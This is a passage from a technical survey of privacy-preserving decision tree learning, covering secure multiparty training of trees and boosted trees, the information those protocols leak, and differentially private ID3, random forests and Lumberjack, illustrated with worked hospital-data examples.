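| Each inner node | 4.0 s | 13.1 s |
| Each leaf | 0.006 s | 0.039 s |
| Data sent during sorting | 3.6 GB | 16.0 GB |

They applied the method to a medical data set of about 290,000 elderly patients with 128 attributes, to predict which patients would need emergency transport to hospital within 30 days. They planned a random forest of 200 trees of depth 4, each trained on 8,192 records and 11 attributes. From the measurements above, they estimated that the semi-honest version would take 497 seconds per tree, or just under 28 hours for the forest. They did not run the secure protocol on these data. Instead, they trained equivalent trees in the clear and compared their accuracy with that of boosted trees trained on the full data. When both models identified 43.8% of the patients who needed transport, 8.8% of the forest's alarms were correct,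 against 9.6% for the boosted trees. When both identified 11.5%, the figures were 23.2% and 25.5%. Only about 2% of patients needed transport, so both models do much better than chance. The gap is partly due to the difference between forests and boosted trees, and probably partly to the small samples.

Hamada and colleagues' protocol also sorts, but it trains a slightly larger and deeper tree in 4.4 seconds, over 100 times faster than the 497-second estimate. The list for each level explains only part of the difference, because sorting alone takes about 165 seconds of the estimate. Faster sorting protocols and software must explain much of the rest.

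### Bucketing instead of sorting

*Privacy-Preserving Training of Tree Ensembles over Continuous Data* (Adams, Choudhary and colleagues, 2021) takes the alternative approach of dividing each attribute's range into a few buckets and considering only the boundaries as cut points. Two semi-honest parties hold additive shares of all the data. They find each attribute's smallest and largest values through a tournament of comparisons on the shares, place equally spaced thresholds between them, and compare every value with every threshold. If the range is 0 to 150 with six buckets, the thresholds are 25, 50, 75, 100 and 125. The value 80 exceeds three of them, so it goes into the fourth bucket, and the parties hold this as shares of (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0).

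Two parties cannot multiply shared numbers as easily as three servers can. They need shares of random numbers a, b and ab, which a trusted outsider distributes beforehand. To multiply x and y, they reveal x − a and y − b, which look random, and then compute their shares of

xy = (x − a)(y − b) + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + ab

The two parties can generate these random numbers themselves, but this takes additional time.

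Adams and colleagues trained a single tree and a random forest on the bucketed data. They also trained extra-trees, a forest in which each tree uses randomly chosen cut points, so the parties don't need to sort or bucket the data. The table gives accuracy for ordinary training with scikit-learn, then for secure training, with the secure running time in brackets. The times exclude preparing the random numbers.

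| Data | Single tree | Random forest | Extra-trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (569 records, 30 attributes) | 93.1% → 90.2% (5 s) | 93.7% → 93.2% (19 s) | 96.3% → 96.5% (35 s) |
| Back pain (310 records, 12 attributes) | 79.0% → 70.0% (3 s) | 82.3% → 68.0% (10 s) | 83.4% → 81.3% (39 s) |
| Gene data (225 records, 12,634 attributes) | 64.9% → 59.6% (91 s) | 63.6% → 62.3% (13 s) | 63.4% → 63.5% (13 s) |
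| Heartbeats (14,552 records, 140 attributes) | 100% → 100% (6 s) | 100% → 100% (80 s) | 100% → 100% (44 s) |

The heartbeat data add little to the comparison because a tree with a single split classifies every record correctly. On the back pain data, the forest lost 14 points of accuracy. Adams and colleagues traced the loss to the bucketing rather than the cryptography, because a scikit-learn forest trained on the same bucketed data without secure computation was about as accurate as their secure forest.

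Bucketing can make a tree less accurate. Suppose attribute A is again whether a patient is over 50, with ages spread evenly from 20 to 80. Five equal buckets have boundaries at 32, 44, 56 and 68. The best single split is at 44 or 56, which puts about 100 of the 1,000 patients on the wrong side. Ordinary training would search for the best cut afresh at every node. More buckets reduce the error but require more comparisons. For 100,000 records and 1,000 attributes, bucketing took 107 seconds with two buckets and 374 seconds with eight.

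Rounding to fixed-point numbers is a smaller source of error. Shares are whole numbers, so the parties have to round decimals. Adams and colleagues multiplied the data by 1,000, so that small values would not round to zero, and kept ten binary digits after the point. Systems that only sort numeric values and count records can avoid this error, because a tree depends on the order of the values, which whole numbers can preserve exactly. To save communication, Adams and colleagues also left out a stopping rule that scikit-learn uses, and they suggest that this reduced accuracy somewhat on small data sets.

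### Boosted trees on vertically partitioned data

Most recent systems train boosted trees for two parties that hold different attributes of the same people. Each party can bucket its own attributes and test them against cut points without cryptography, which saves work. But only one party knows the labels, and neither may learn which records reach a node.

Boosting gives each patient a score, which the sigmoid function p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns into a probability of being sick. The next tree uses two gradients for each patient, g = y − p and h = p(1 − p), where y is 1 for a sick patient and 0 for a healthy one. If G and H are the sums of g and h over a group of patients, the best split has the largest total of G²/H over its two groups. This formula leaves out a constant that damps small groups.

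In the first tree every score is 0, so p is 0.5, h is 0.25, and g is 0.5 for sick patients and −0.5 for healthy ones. For A, the first group has G = 100 and H = 100, the second has G = −150 and H = 150, and the total is 100 + 150 = 250. For B, the total is 20 + 80 = 100, so boosting also picks A. Each leaf then adds G/H to its patients' scores, which is 1 for the first group and −1 for the second.

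In later trees the scores differ from patient to patient, so the parties must compute the sigmoid and the divisions on shares. *Guard-GBDT* approximates the sigmoid and the leaf values in segments with lookup tables, and evaluates splits with a formula that needs no division. It also shortens the messages. A gradient lies between −1 and 1, so with 16 binary digits after the point it needs only 18 masked bits, whereas earlier systems sent 64.

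The tests used five data sets of 699 to 581,012 records, with eight buckets per attribute. Accuracy stayed within one or two percentage points of XGBoost, a standard boosted-tree library, trained on unprotected data. On a simulated local network, training was up to 12.21 times as fast as one of two earlier systems, HEP-XGB and SiGBDT, and up to 2.71 times as fast as the other. The two systems are swapped between the paper's abstract and introduction, so it is unclear which figure belongs to which. A trusted third party supplies the random numbers, as in Adams and colleagues' system.

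Lu, Huang and colleagues report in *Squirrel* that training takes less than 6 seconds per tree for 50,000 records, over 28 times faster than an earlier system called Pivot, and about 90 seconds per tree for more than a million records over a long-distance network. At the latter rate, 100 trees would take about two and a half hours. In *SecureGBM* (2019), each training round took 3 to 64 times as long as ordinary training with LightGBM, another standard library, and the slowdown was smaller for larger data sets. The model lost less than 3% in AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones.

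### What faster protocols disclose

The protocols of Abspoel and colleagues and of Hamada and colleagues meet a strict version of Lindell and Pinkas's simulation standard, because the servers output only shares of a tree. Many other protocols give up some secrecy for speed. Chatel and colleagues analysed 103 papers on collaborative tree learning and found that the efficient solutions often leak some information, while the few that protect the data from end to end do not suit every setting.

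In some designs, a coordinator asks each party for its counts, combines them and publishes the result so that training can move to the next level of the tree. The coordinator therefore sees each party's own counts, such as the 180 and 120 that two hospitals contribute to a total of 300. Secret sharing would hide these counts.

Stronger claims accompany two recent two-party systems for boosted trees. Lu and colleagues state that Squirrel reveals no sensitive intermediate information, and Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2024) state the same of NodeGuard. These claims may still allow some leakage, since they cover only "sensitive" information. *Guard-GBDT* lists the shape of the tree as leakage for Squirrel, four other systems and itself. In its own protocol, both parties also learn who owns the winning attribute at each node, and the owner learns the attribute and the cut point. If the hospital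 holds A and the insurer holds B and the diagnoses, then when A wins, the hospital learns that A separates the sick from the healthy better than B does. The membership bits and leaf values stay secret, so the hospital does not learn anyone's diagnosis directly.

Disclosing the gradient sums is much riskier. *Guard-GBDT* notes this leak in ELXGB, which trains on the same kind of data. In the first tree, the sums G = 100 and H = 100 for A's first value reveal the counts. Each patient adds 0.25 to H, so there are 400 patients. Each sick patient adds 0.5 to G and each healthy one subtracts 0.5, so 200 more are sick than healthy, which makes 300 sick. A party that knows everyone's age and sees the sums for every cut point can also learn individual diagnoses. If only one patient is 71, the G sums for "up to 70" and "up to 71" differ by that patient's gradient, which shows whether the patient is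 sick. ELXGB adds noise to protect the labels, but an attacker might still recover them from the model.

In SecureBoost, an earlier system, the party without the labels adds up encrypted gradients and the party with the labels decrypts the sums. The label holder already knows the diagnoses, but the sums may reveal the other party's attributes. After the first few trees, patients have many different gradients, so the sum for a small bucket may fit only one combination of patients, which would show the label holder who is in that bucket. The party without the labels receives leaf values, which may leak labels. For example, a leaf value of 1 in the first tree means that 75% of the patients in the leaf are sick.

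The parties could also reveal which records reach each node. The owner of the winning attribute would announce which records go left, and the servers would no longer need their long lists of membership bits. But if the hospital announced the 400 patients with A's first value, the insurer would learn A for all 1,000 patients, even if nobody published the tree.

Keeping the tree secret also requires more computation after training. To classify a new patient with a fully secret-shared tree, the servers must evaluate every node, because the path the patient takes would reveal something about both the patient and the tree. A tree of depth 10 therefore needs 1,023 secret comparisons instead of ten ordinary ones.

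## Differentially private ID3: Friedman and Schuster, 2010

A hospital that holds all 1,000 records can grow a tree without cryptography, but it needs a way to make the tree safe to publish. Blum, Dwork and colleagues (2005) took up this problem in *Practical Privacy*, after noting that the ID3 protocol of Lindell and Pinkas leaves it open. The hospital acts as the trusted party of central differential privacy. It adds noise to its answers to the tree-growing algorithm's queries and publishes only the resulting tree.

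### Noise for numbers and noise for choices

The Laplace mechanism protects a number:

published value = true value + Lap(Δ/ε)

Δ is the sensitivity of the number, and Lap(Δ/ε) is random noise whose density peaks at zero and falls by a factor of e (2.72) for every Δ/ε away from zero. If one more patient changes the true value by Δ, the curve shifts by Δ, and its height at any point changes by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires. The noise has a standard deviation of √2·Δ/ε. Adding or removing a patient changes a count by at most 1, so at ε = 0.1 the typical error in the count of 300 sick patients with A's first value is about 14.

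The exponential mechanism protects a choice. It gives each candidate r a score u(r) and picks r with probability proportional to

exp(ε·u(r) / 2Δ)

Here Δ is the most that one record can change any candidate's score. Adding one patient changes each candidate's weight, and the sum of the weights, by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), so no candidate's probability changes by more than a factor of e^ε. The mechanism outputs only the name of the chosen candidate. Chaves, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private Selection using Smooth Sensitivity*, mention an equivalent procedure that adds Gumbel noise to every score and outputs the candidate with the highest result.

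### Budgets add up along a path

A tree needs many such steps, and *A Practical Differentially Private Random Decision Tree Classifier* (Jagannathan, Pillaipakkamnatt and Wright, 2012) sets out the two rules for calculating their total ε. Under sequential composition, the ε values of steps on the same records add up. Under parallel composition, the total for steps on groups with no records in common is only the largest ε among them, because adding or removing one patient affects only one group.

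Each patient belongs to exactly one node on each level of the tree, so the nodes on a level can each use the level's full privacy budget. The tree's total budget is the sum along a path from the root to a leaf, so it grows with the tree's depth but not its width. If the hospital uses 0.2 at the root, 0.2 at each of the two nodes below and 0.1 at each of the four leaves, the tree uses 0.5 in total, not the 1.0 given by adding up all seven nodes.

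Within a node, the four counts for attribute A and the diagnosis use a single ε of the privacy budget, since each patient appears in only one of them. The four counts for B cover the same patients again, so they use another ε.

### ID3 on noisy counts

Blum and colleagues described a private ID3 that sees the data only through noisy counts. At each node it does the following:

1. It asks for the number of records at the node and the number in each class.
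2. If no attributes remain, or the node is too small compared with the noise, it makes a leaf and labels it with the class that has the largest noisy count.
3. Otherwise, for every attribute, it asks how many records have each value and how many have each combination of value and class.
4. It computes the information gain from these noisy counts, leaving out terms with very small counts, and splits on the attribute with the largest gain.

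Small counts need this care because the score contains logarithms of ratios, which become erratic when the noise is as large as the counts. Blum and colleagues proved that, at a large enough node, the chosen attribute's information gain is very likely to be within a set tolerance of the highest available. Lindell and Pinkas had allowed a similar tolerance for a different reason.

The paper predates differential privacy and uses a slightly different guarantee. If an observer knows every other record and asks T questions, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the answers must not raise the logarithm of the observer's odds on any statement about a patient by more than ε. The paper adds Gaussian noise to the answers, with variance proportional to T. Later researchers replaced it with Laplace noise to get pure differential privacy, where δ = 0.

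The difficulty is the number of questions. Fletcher and Islam (2016), in *Decision Tree Classification with Differential Privacy*, worked out what each query gets from a total budget β if the data have m attributes and the tree has d levels, counting the root and the leaves:

ε per query = β / (2md)

With ten attributes and five levels, that is a hundredth of the budget. If β = 1, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of 141, which is more than the 100 healthy patients with A's first value in the hospital example.

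The factor of 2 is avoidable, because the number of patients with each value of A is the sum of its class counts. Jagannathan and colleagues chose to query such totals separately, arguing that a sum of noisy counts varies more than a single noisy count. This is true at equal ε, but the separate query takes half the budget. With two classes, a total queried on half the budget has a standard deviation of 2.83/ε, while a sum of two class counts that each get the full ε has 2/ε. With four classes, the two methods give equally noisy totals, but summing still halves the noise in the class counts.

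The factor of m is the larger source of waste, because the algorithm uses privacy budget to get a full table of counts for every attribute but needs the tables only to find the best attribute.

### One query for each split

In *Data Mining with Differential Privacy* (2010), Friedman and Schuster warned that naive use of a query interface that guarantees privacy can still give inferior results. Their algorithm makes two queries at each internal node, using the Laplace mechanism to estimate the number of records and the exponential mechanism to choose the attribute to split on. At a leaf, it uses the Laplace mechanism to estimate the class counts. Each query gets a budget of β/(2d), which Fletcher and Islam describe as an m-fold improvement. With ten attributes and five levels, each query gets a tenth of the total budget instead of a hundredth.

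Additional attributes still make the choice slightly harder. For a close relative of the exponential mechanism, Chaves and colleagues give a bound showing that, with k candidates, the chosen candidate's score is on average at most 2Δ(ln k + 1)/ε below the best. Going from two candidates to ten about doubles this bound but multiplies the noise in the counting approach by five.

### Why the simplest score won

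The mechanism needs a score, and Friedman and Schuster compared several, including information gain and the Gini index. Every candidate at a node covers the same records, so these two scores can be the total impurity left after the split (the number of records times the weighted average impurity), negated so that higher is better. The cruder Max score adds up the size of the largest class in each group, which is the number of records the tree would classify correctly if it stopped after that split.

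The table applies the three scores to the hospital's 1,000 patients. The column for ε = 0.1 assumes that the choice at the root uses the entire privacy budget. In the last column, the same budget covers a whole tree with two splits on each path. Such a tree has three levels with two queries each, so the choice at the root gets a sixth of the budget, or about 0.0167.

| Score | A | B | Gap | Sensitivity | A chosen, ε = 0.1 | A chosen, ε = 0.0167 |
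|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 750 | 650 | 100 | 1 | 99% | 70% |
| Gini index | −375 | −450 | 75 | 2 | 87% | 58% |
| Information gain (bits) | −811 | −926 | 115 | 11.4 | 62% | 52% |

For Max at ε = 0.1, the weights of A and B differ by a factor of exp(0.1 × 100/2) ≈ 148, so the mechanism picks A about 148 times in 149. For information gain, the factor is only exp(0.1 × 115/22.8) ≈ 1.65. Information gain has the largest score gap between A and B, but the mechanism divides the gap by the sensitivity, which gives 100 for Max, 37.5 for the Gini index and 10 for information gain.

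Sensitivity is the most that one patient can change a score, and for the two impurity measures the largest change occurs in a pure group. Suppose 1,000 patients in a group are all healthy, and one sick patient joins them. The total entropy rises from 0 to 11.4 bits, and the total Gini impurity from 0 to nearly 2. The Max score stays at 1,000, the size of the largest class, and one patient can change it by at most 1.

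With enough data, the choice of score matters less, because the gap grows in proportion to the number of records while the sensitivity hardly grows. If the hospital had 10,000 patients in the same proportions, information gain at ε = 0.1 would pick A 98% of the time.

Max can miss informative splits, which is why ordinary tree algorithms seldom use it. Suppose that only 100 of 1,000 patients are sick, and that an attribute puts all of them in a group of 250, leaving 750 patients who are all healthy. This split is very informative, but most patients in both groups are healthy, so the Max score is 150 + 750 = 900, the same as with no split. The total Gini impurity, however, falls from 180 to 120.

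### Noise that depends on the data

In the hospital's own data, one more patient would change the entropy score of A or B by at most about 2 bits, far less than 11.4. If the mechanism could use 2 as the sensitivity, it would choose A about 95% of the time with information gain at ε = 0.1. But this local sensitivity depends on the records, so the amount of noise would leak information about them. Smooth sensitivity, which Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith introduced in 2007, is a safer intermediate value. For every dataset, it multiplies the local sensitivity by e^(−βt), where t is the number of records that differ from the real data and β is a small constant, and takes the largest result. Datasets far from the real one therefore have little effect, and changing one record changes the smooth sensitivity only slightly.

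Fletcher and Islam suggested in 2016 that smooth sensitivity might let greedy trees match the accuracy of trees with random splits, but left the question open. Chaves and colleagues proved that replacing Δ with smooth sensitivity in the exponential mechanism breaks differential privacy. Their alternative, Smooth Noisy Max, adds noise scaled to the smooth sensitivity to each score and selects the option with the highest noisy score. In their tests on greedy trees, it was more accurate than existing selection methods, and they proved that it is never worse under mild conditions.

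### Numeric attributes

A split on a numeric attribute can also reveal a real value, for example if the tree tests whether a patient is older than 63 because a patient aged 63 was in the data. The ages in the data divide the scale into intervals, and all cut points within an interval split the patients the same way, so they have the same score. To avoid the leak, Friedman and Schuster use the exponential mechanism to pick an interval, giving longer ones proportionally more weight, and then draw the cut point uniformly from it.

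In the version of the example where A is age, 400 patients are 65 and 600 are 35. The hospital has to fix the limits of the scale, here 20 and 80, without looking at the data, because using the lowest and highest ages on file would also leak information. Any cut between 35 and 65 has a Max score of 750, while a cut outside that interval leaves everyone on one side and scores 550. Both regions cover 30 years in total, so at ε = 0.1 the mechanism is e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely to choose a cut from the middle one. The published cut might be 41 or 58, neither of which is a patient's age.

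Each numeric attribute needs its own query to find a split point before the attributes can be compared. Fletcher and Islam give each query β/((2 + n)d) of the privacy budget β, where n is the number of numeric attributes and d is the number of levels in the tree. With six numeric attributes and six levels, each query gets 1/48 of the budget, compared with 1/12 if there are no numeric attributes. In 2016 they knew of no method that used less of the budget and kept the full guarantee, apart from grouping the values into bins beforehand.

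The counting approach does even worse if it treats every cut as a separate query. According to *FedGA-Tree* (2025), the budget at a node must then cover all potential splits, whose number grows with the number of distinct values. Sixty cuts on age would multiply the noise by 60. A histogram uses much less of the budget, because each patient falls into only one bin and the whole histogram counts as one query. Counting the patients below a cut means adding up bins, but their noise partly cancels, so summing 30 bins increases it only by a factor of √30 ≈ 5.5. PrivaTree, the system in *Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning* (2023), chooses its splits from such private histograms.

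### When to stop, and what to prune

A private algorithm has to stop before its nodes are pure, because noise swamps small groups and each further level takes a share of the budget. Friedman and Schuster fix the maximum depth in advance, which also settles how to divide the budget. They also stop when the noisy number of records at a node is too small for the noise. Fletcher and Islam give the threshold as

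√2·|C| / ε

where |C| is the number of classes. The noise on one class count has a standard deviation of √2/ε, so the rule stops the tree when the average class count drops below the typical noise. With two classes and ε = 0.1 per query, a group needs at least 28 patients. If 0.1 has to cover the six queries of the tree in the last column of the table, it needs 170. Friedman and Schuster arrived at the rule by experiment, and Fletcher and Islam later explained why it worked.

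This check uses up to half of the budget, and Fletcher and Islam doubt that the extra precision is worth it. But the counts can be reused in pruning, because C4.5's pruning method estimates errors from the training counts and needs no separate test data. Noisy counts are inconsistent, though. For example, the two groups under a split might add up to 1,013 patients when the root has 990. Friedman and Schuster therefore first rescale the counts so that every level has the same total and the classes at a node add up to its size. Rescaling and pruning use no extra budget because they rely only on numbers that are already private.

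Friedman and Schuster worried that merging leaves during pruning would accumulate noise. Fletcher and Islam point out that merging actually reduces the noise relative to the count. When four leaves of similar size merge, the count grows fourfold but the noise only doubles, so a pruned tree has more reliable counts.

### Tests on synthetic and real records

On synthetic data, Friedman and Schuster found that their algorithm could match the accuracy and privacy of the naive version with about a tenth of the training records. They also tested it on real data, using the 45,222 complete records in the Adult income dataset. They grew trees up to depth 5 with total privacy budgets from 1 to 10, and compared them with J48, a standard non-private implementation of C4.5. Max gave the most accurate private trees, the Gini index came close, and information gain was worst, the same order as in the hospital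 example.

These budgets are large. At ε = 10, one record can change the probability of an output by a factor of 22,000. Friedman and Schuster chose them to compensate for the modest size of the data. Adult has six numeric attributes, so with six levels a total budget of 1 leaves 0.021 for each query, and the stopping rule would require about 136 records at a node. As in the earlier tests on Adult, the accuracy figures need caution because most people in the dataset have the lower income.

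Jagannathan and colleagues tested the noisy-count version of ID3 on three smaller datasets, with a total ε of 0.5. The noise column shows the standard deviation of the noise in a single count, calculated from their settings.

| Data | Records | Queries | Noise | Ordinary ID3 | Most common class | Private ID3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursery | 12,960 | 36 | 102 | 98% | 33% | 46% |
| Congressional votes | 435 | 136 | 385 | 94% | 61% | 40% |
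| Mushroom | 8,124 | 253 | 716 | 100% | 52% | 56% |

On the voting records, the noise was almost as large as the dataset, and the private tree did worse than always guessing the majority party. On the mushroom data, which ordinary ID3 classifies perfectly, the private tree did barely better than guessing.

Part of this failure comes from the way they divided the budget. The number of queries is not known in advance, so they assumed that a path might use every attribute. Mushroom has 22 attributes, which gives 22 + 21 + … + 1 = 253 queries. Limiting each path to five splits would cut this to 100 queries and the noise to 283, which is still very large for groups that shrink at every level. They did not run the exponential mechanism on these data, so the test provides little evidence about it. They concluded that small datasets need algorithms that make fewer queries.

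### Noisy counts against randomised records

This comparison between a trusted hospital and a collector of randomised reports uses ε = 0.85, the value for a single answer in Du and Zhan's scheme at θ = 0.7. To match the local definition, neighbouring datasets must differ by one changed record, which can alter two of the four counts for A and the diagnosis. The four counts together therefore have sensitivity 2, and the typical error of each is √2 × 2/0.85 ≈ 3.3 records.

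The error on the same count was about 31 in Du and Zhan's scheme and 54 under generalised randomised response, which protects the whole report. With a million patients in the same proportions, the hospital's error would stay at 3.3, but the error in Du and Zhan's scheme would rise to about 990. That is a smaller fraction of the count than before, but 300 times the hospital's error.

This advantage shrinks as the hospital answers more questions, because each answer uses some of the privacy budget, whereas the collector can reuse the randomised records freely. If the hospital publishes ten such tables for a total ε of 0.85, the error of each rises to about 33, roughly the same as with randomised records. With a million patients, it could publish about 300 tables before the errors became equal.

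### How many records a private tree needs

The result of Blum and colleagues covers one split at a time. *Scalable and Provably Accurate Algorithms for Differentially Private Distributed Decision Tree Learning* (Wang, Dick and Balcan, 2020) proved the first accuracy guarantee for a whole private tree grown from the top down. The guarantee rests on the weak learning assumption that, however the data are weighted, some candidate split predicts the class with an error of at most 1/2 − γ, which is at least γ better than guessing. Kearns and Mansour had shown in 1999 that, under this assumption, ordinary greedy algorithms reach any training error η after (1/η)^(O(log(1/η)/γ²)) splits.

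Noise can upset this argument in two ways. The algorithm may pass over a leaf that it ought to split because its noisy size looks too small, or it may choose a poor split. Wang and colleagues show that both become unlikely with enough records, and that the private tree then needs a number of splits of the same order. If the tree has M splits and each level gets an equal share of the budget, a sufficient number of records is, up to logarithmic factors,

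M³ / (η²γ²ε)

Halving ε thus doubles the number of records needed, and doubling the number of splits multiplies it by eight. This bound is for private selection, in which the algorithm selects the best split without publishing the other scores. Using noisy counts instead multiplies the number of records needed by the number of candidate splits, which was 159 for the Adult dataset in Friedman and Schuster's tests.

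The formula leaves out constants, so it shows how the requirement grows but not whether 1,000 patients are enough for a hospital. It also covers only errors on the training records. The assumption can fail too. If patients are sick exactly when two attributes have the same value, and all four combinations are equally common, neither attribute alone predicts illness better than guessing, so a greedy algorithm has no basis for choosing a split even without noise.

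Wang and colleagues also tried setting aside half the budget for labelling the leaves and giving each level of splits half as much as the level above it, because early splits affect the most records. This tended to be more accurate than equal shares, but it leaves deep levels very little. The tenth level gets about a thousandth of the budget for splits, so its choices are close to random.

Their experiments covered seven datasets, with trees of up to 512 splits, values of ε from 1/8 to 512, and 100 runs of each setting. Accuracy generally rose with ε until it matched that of the tree without noise. But on a dataset of advertisement clicks, some private trees were more accurate on new records than the tree without noise. Wang and colleagues found that the algorithm without noise had made some unlucky greedy choices, which a little noise prevented.

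When the privacy budget is very small, using part of it to choose splits carefully can be a waste. PrivaTree was tested with trees of depth 4, which have at most 16 leaves, against DiffPrivLib, a software library whose trees choose splits at random and use the budget only for the labels. PrivaTree was significantly more accurate at higher budgets, but random splits did best at extremely small ones.

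## Differentially private random forests and boosted trees

Random splits do well on very small privacy budgets because a split picked without looking at the records reveals nothing about them, so the whole budget can go to the leaves. Jagannathan and colleagues used this idea to build a random forest, a set of trees that the algorithm grows separately and combines by voting or averaging. They presented it first in a 2009 workshop paper and then in the 2012 paper that tested private ID3.

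### Trees drawn at random

The algorithm builds the structure of each tree before it reads any records. At every node it randomly picks an attribute not already used on that path, and it stops at a fixed depth. It then sends the training records down the tree and counts the classes in each leaf. Each patient's record reaches exactly one leaf, so adding Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to every count makes the tree private. Every patient appears in every tree, so a forest of N trees needs noise of scale N/ε for the same guarantee. To classify a new patient, the forest adds up the noisy counts in the leaves that the patient's record reaches.

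The ordinary algorithm also removes branches that no record reached. The private version has to keep them, because otherwise a branch kept for a single patient could reveal that someone with those attributes was in the data.

Most random trees do not split on the attributes that predict the class. In *Differentially- and non-differentially-private random decision trees*, Bojarski, Choromanska and colleagues (2014) used the fact that the votes of such trees divide about evenly between the classes, so the few trees with useful splits can decide the majority. They proved that the number of trees needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of records, but the constants are large. With 1,000 records, one of their guarantees for private forests holds with positive probability only if the forest has more than 1,380 trees.

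A random forest also lacks one of the main attractions of decision trees. Its trees split on randomly chosen attributes, so a doctor can't read off which ones predict the illness.

Jagannathan and colleagues tested ten-tree forests on the nursery and mushroom data and five-tree forests on the voting records. At ε = 1, the forest was about 20 percentage points more accurate than private ID3 on the mushroom data and about 40 points more accurate on the much smaller voting data. Accuracy fell gradually as ε went down from 5, and at 0.01 there was too much noise for the forest to predict well. Adding new patients takes little computation because the hospital runs only their records through the same trees, adds fresh noise to the new counts and adds these to the old ones. Each patient is in only one batch, so ε stays the same, but the noise builds up with each update and accuracy slowly drops.

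### Depth, number of trees and records per leaf

Suppose the hospital records 16 yes-or-no attributes for each of its 1,000 patients and only A is related to the diagnosis. The total ε is 1, and the patients spread evenly over the leaves. The last three columns give the chance that noise reverses the majority in a leaf where three quarters of the patients are sick, as in A's first group.

| Depth | Patients per leaf | Paths that test A | Wrong label, 1 tree | Wrong label, 10 trees | Wrong label, 50 trees |
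|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 12.5% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 9% |
| 5 | 31 | 31% | under 0.01% | 19% | 42% |
| 8 | 4 | 50% | 14% | 45% | 49% |

Deeper trees are more likely to test A but leave fewer patients in each leaf. More trees make it more likely that some of them test A, but each tree gets a smaller share of the budget, so its counts are noisier. Adding up the counts over the forest only partly makes up for this. Going from one tree to ten multiplies the total difference between sick and healthy by ten, but it multiplies the total noise by about 32, because each tree has ten times as much noise and summing ten trees multiplies that by √10.

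Jagannathan and colleagues set the depth to the smaller of k/2 and ⌊log_b n⌋ − 1, where k is the number of attributes, b the average number of values per attribute and n the number of records. For the hospital this gives a depth of 8, with four patients per leaf, which is too deep for ten trees, as the table shows. For the voting data, which have 435 records, the rule gives a depth of 7 and an average of 3.4 records per leaf, while the noise has a standard deviation of 7 at ε = 1. The forest still worked on these data, probably because members of a party vote alike and many of the records fall in a few leaves.

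Clumping can also hurt by leaving other leaves nearly empty. *Balance is key* (2020) addresses this by splitting at private estimates of the median, so that each side of a split gets about the same number of records.

Another remedy is to give each tree different patients. Because the trees then share no records, each can use the full ε. With ten trees, however, each tree gets only 100 patients. Its counts are a tenth as large, so the original noise distorts them as much as ten times the noise would distort the full counts. Fletcher and Islam's *Differentially Private Random Decision Forests using Smooth Sensitivity* (2016) avoids this problem by publishing only the majority label of each leaf. If a leaf has 30 sick patients and 10 healthy ones, no single patient can change its label, so the label needs much less noise than the counts. They recommend 100 trees.

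A third remedy is to accept a small δ and use Gaussian noise, which needs to grow only with √N. For 50 trees at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, its standard deviation is about 30, compared with 71 for Laplace noise. For ten trees, the two standard deviations are nearly equal.

### Lumberjack: deep trees with private pruning

A tree depth that suits one part of the data may not suit another. *Lumberjack* (Lebeda, Erb and colleagues, 2026) shows this with 10,000 points in two crescent shapes and a small cluster of outliers. As the outliers move farther away, the range of each attribute grows up to a thousandfold and most random splits land in empty space. Random trees of depth 10 then fail to separate the crescents, even without noise.

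Lumberjack also draws its splits at random, but it uses three quarters of the privacy budget to decide where to stop. It first draws very deep trees, with up to 100 levels of splits, then keeps the splits only at heavy nodes, meaning those with more records than a threshold. A node that is not heavy but has a heavy parent becomes a leaf, and the algorithm removes everything below it. The exponential mechanism uses the last quarter of the budget to choose the leaf labels, and the trees vote on the prediction.

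A simple way to find the heavy nodes is to go down the tree level by level and compare each node's noisy count with the threshold. Each patient belongs to one node per level, so in a tree with h levels a patient can affect h counts. For Gaussian noise, the sensitivity of the counts is the square root of the sum of their squared changes, which here is √h.

Lumberjack needs far fewer tests because counts can only fall on the way down. If a node is heavy, so are all its ancestors. If it is light, so are all its descendants. The algorithm therefore tests the middle level first and continues in the half that remains undecided, as in a binary search. Suppose a tree has 15 levels, numbered from 0 at the root to 14, and the threshold is 43 patients. On one path the counts start at 1,000, 520, 300, 160, 90, 60, 38 and 21. Leaving the noise aside, the search runs as follows:

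1. Level 7 has 21 patients, so it and all the levels below it are light.
2. Level 3, in the middle of the remaining seven, has 160, so levels 0 to 3 are heavy.
3. Level 5 has 60, so levels 4 and 5 are heavy.
4. Level 6 has 38, so it is light and becomes a leaf.

Four tests settle all 15 levels. Paths overlap near the root, but the algorithm never tests a node again once it has marked it, so no patient affects more than 1 + ⌊log₂ h⌋ tests. The sensitivity is

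√(1 + ⌊log₂ h⌋)

For h = 15 this is √4 = 2, compared with √15 ≈ 3.87 for testing level by level. For h = 100 it is √7 ≈ 2.65, compared with 10.

Deep trees also have many empty nodes. In a tree with 100 levels, the middle level can have 2⁵⁰ nodes, nearly all of them empty, and adding noise to their counts would make some of them look heavy. Lumberjack marks every empty node as light without adding noise, which slightly weakens the privacy guarantee. If a patient is alone in a node, there is a tiny chance that noise lifts the count of 1 above the threshold, which could never happen without the patient. The threshold has to be high enough for δ to cover that chance.

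At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the smallest safe threshold for one tree with 15 levels is about 43 patients, compared with about 87 for level-by-level tests that treat empty nodes the same way. With 100 levels, the thresholds are 58 and about 240. Two earlier methods for the same problem needed thresholds of 8,011 and 735,637 for such a tree. Lebeda and colleagues proved that, in deep trees, any private method needs a threshold at least of the order of log(1/δ)/ε.

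A forest needs a higher threshold than a single tree because its trees share the privacy budget. For the 30 trees that Lebeda and colleagues grew on the Adult data, their formula gives a threshold of about 470 people at a total ε of 1. That is small relative to the roughly 39,000 training records, but with the hospital's 1,000 patients, most paths would end after one or two splits.

### Accuracy against earlier forests

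Lebeda and colleagues tested Lumberjack on the Adult data and on four tasks from Folktables, a collection based on US census surveys, using California records. The four tasks were to predict income, employment, public health coverage and travel time to work, each with 138,554 to 378,817 records. They used ε values of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 with δ = 10⁻⁶ and averaged the results over five runs.

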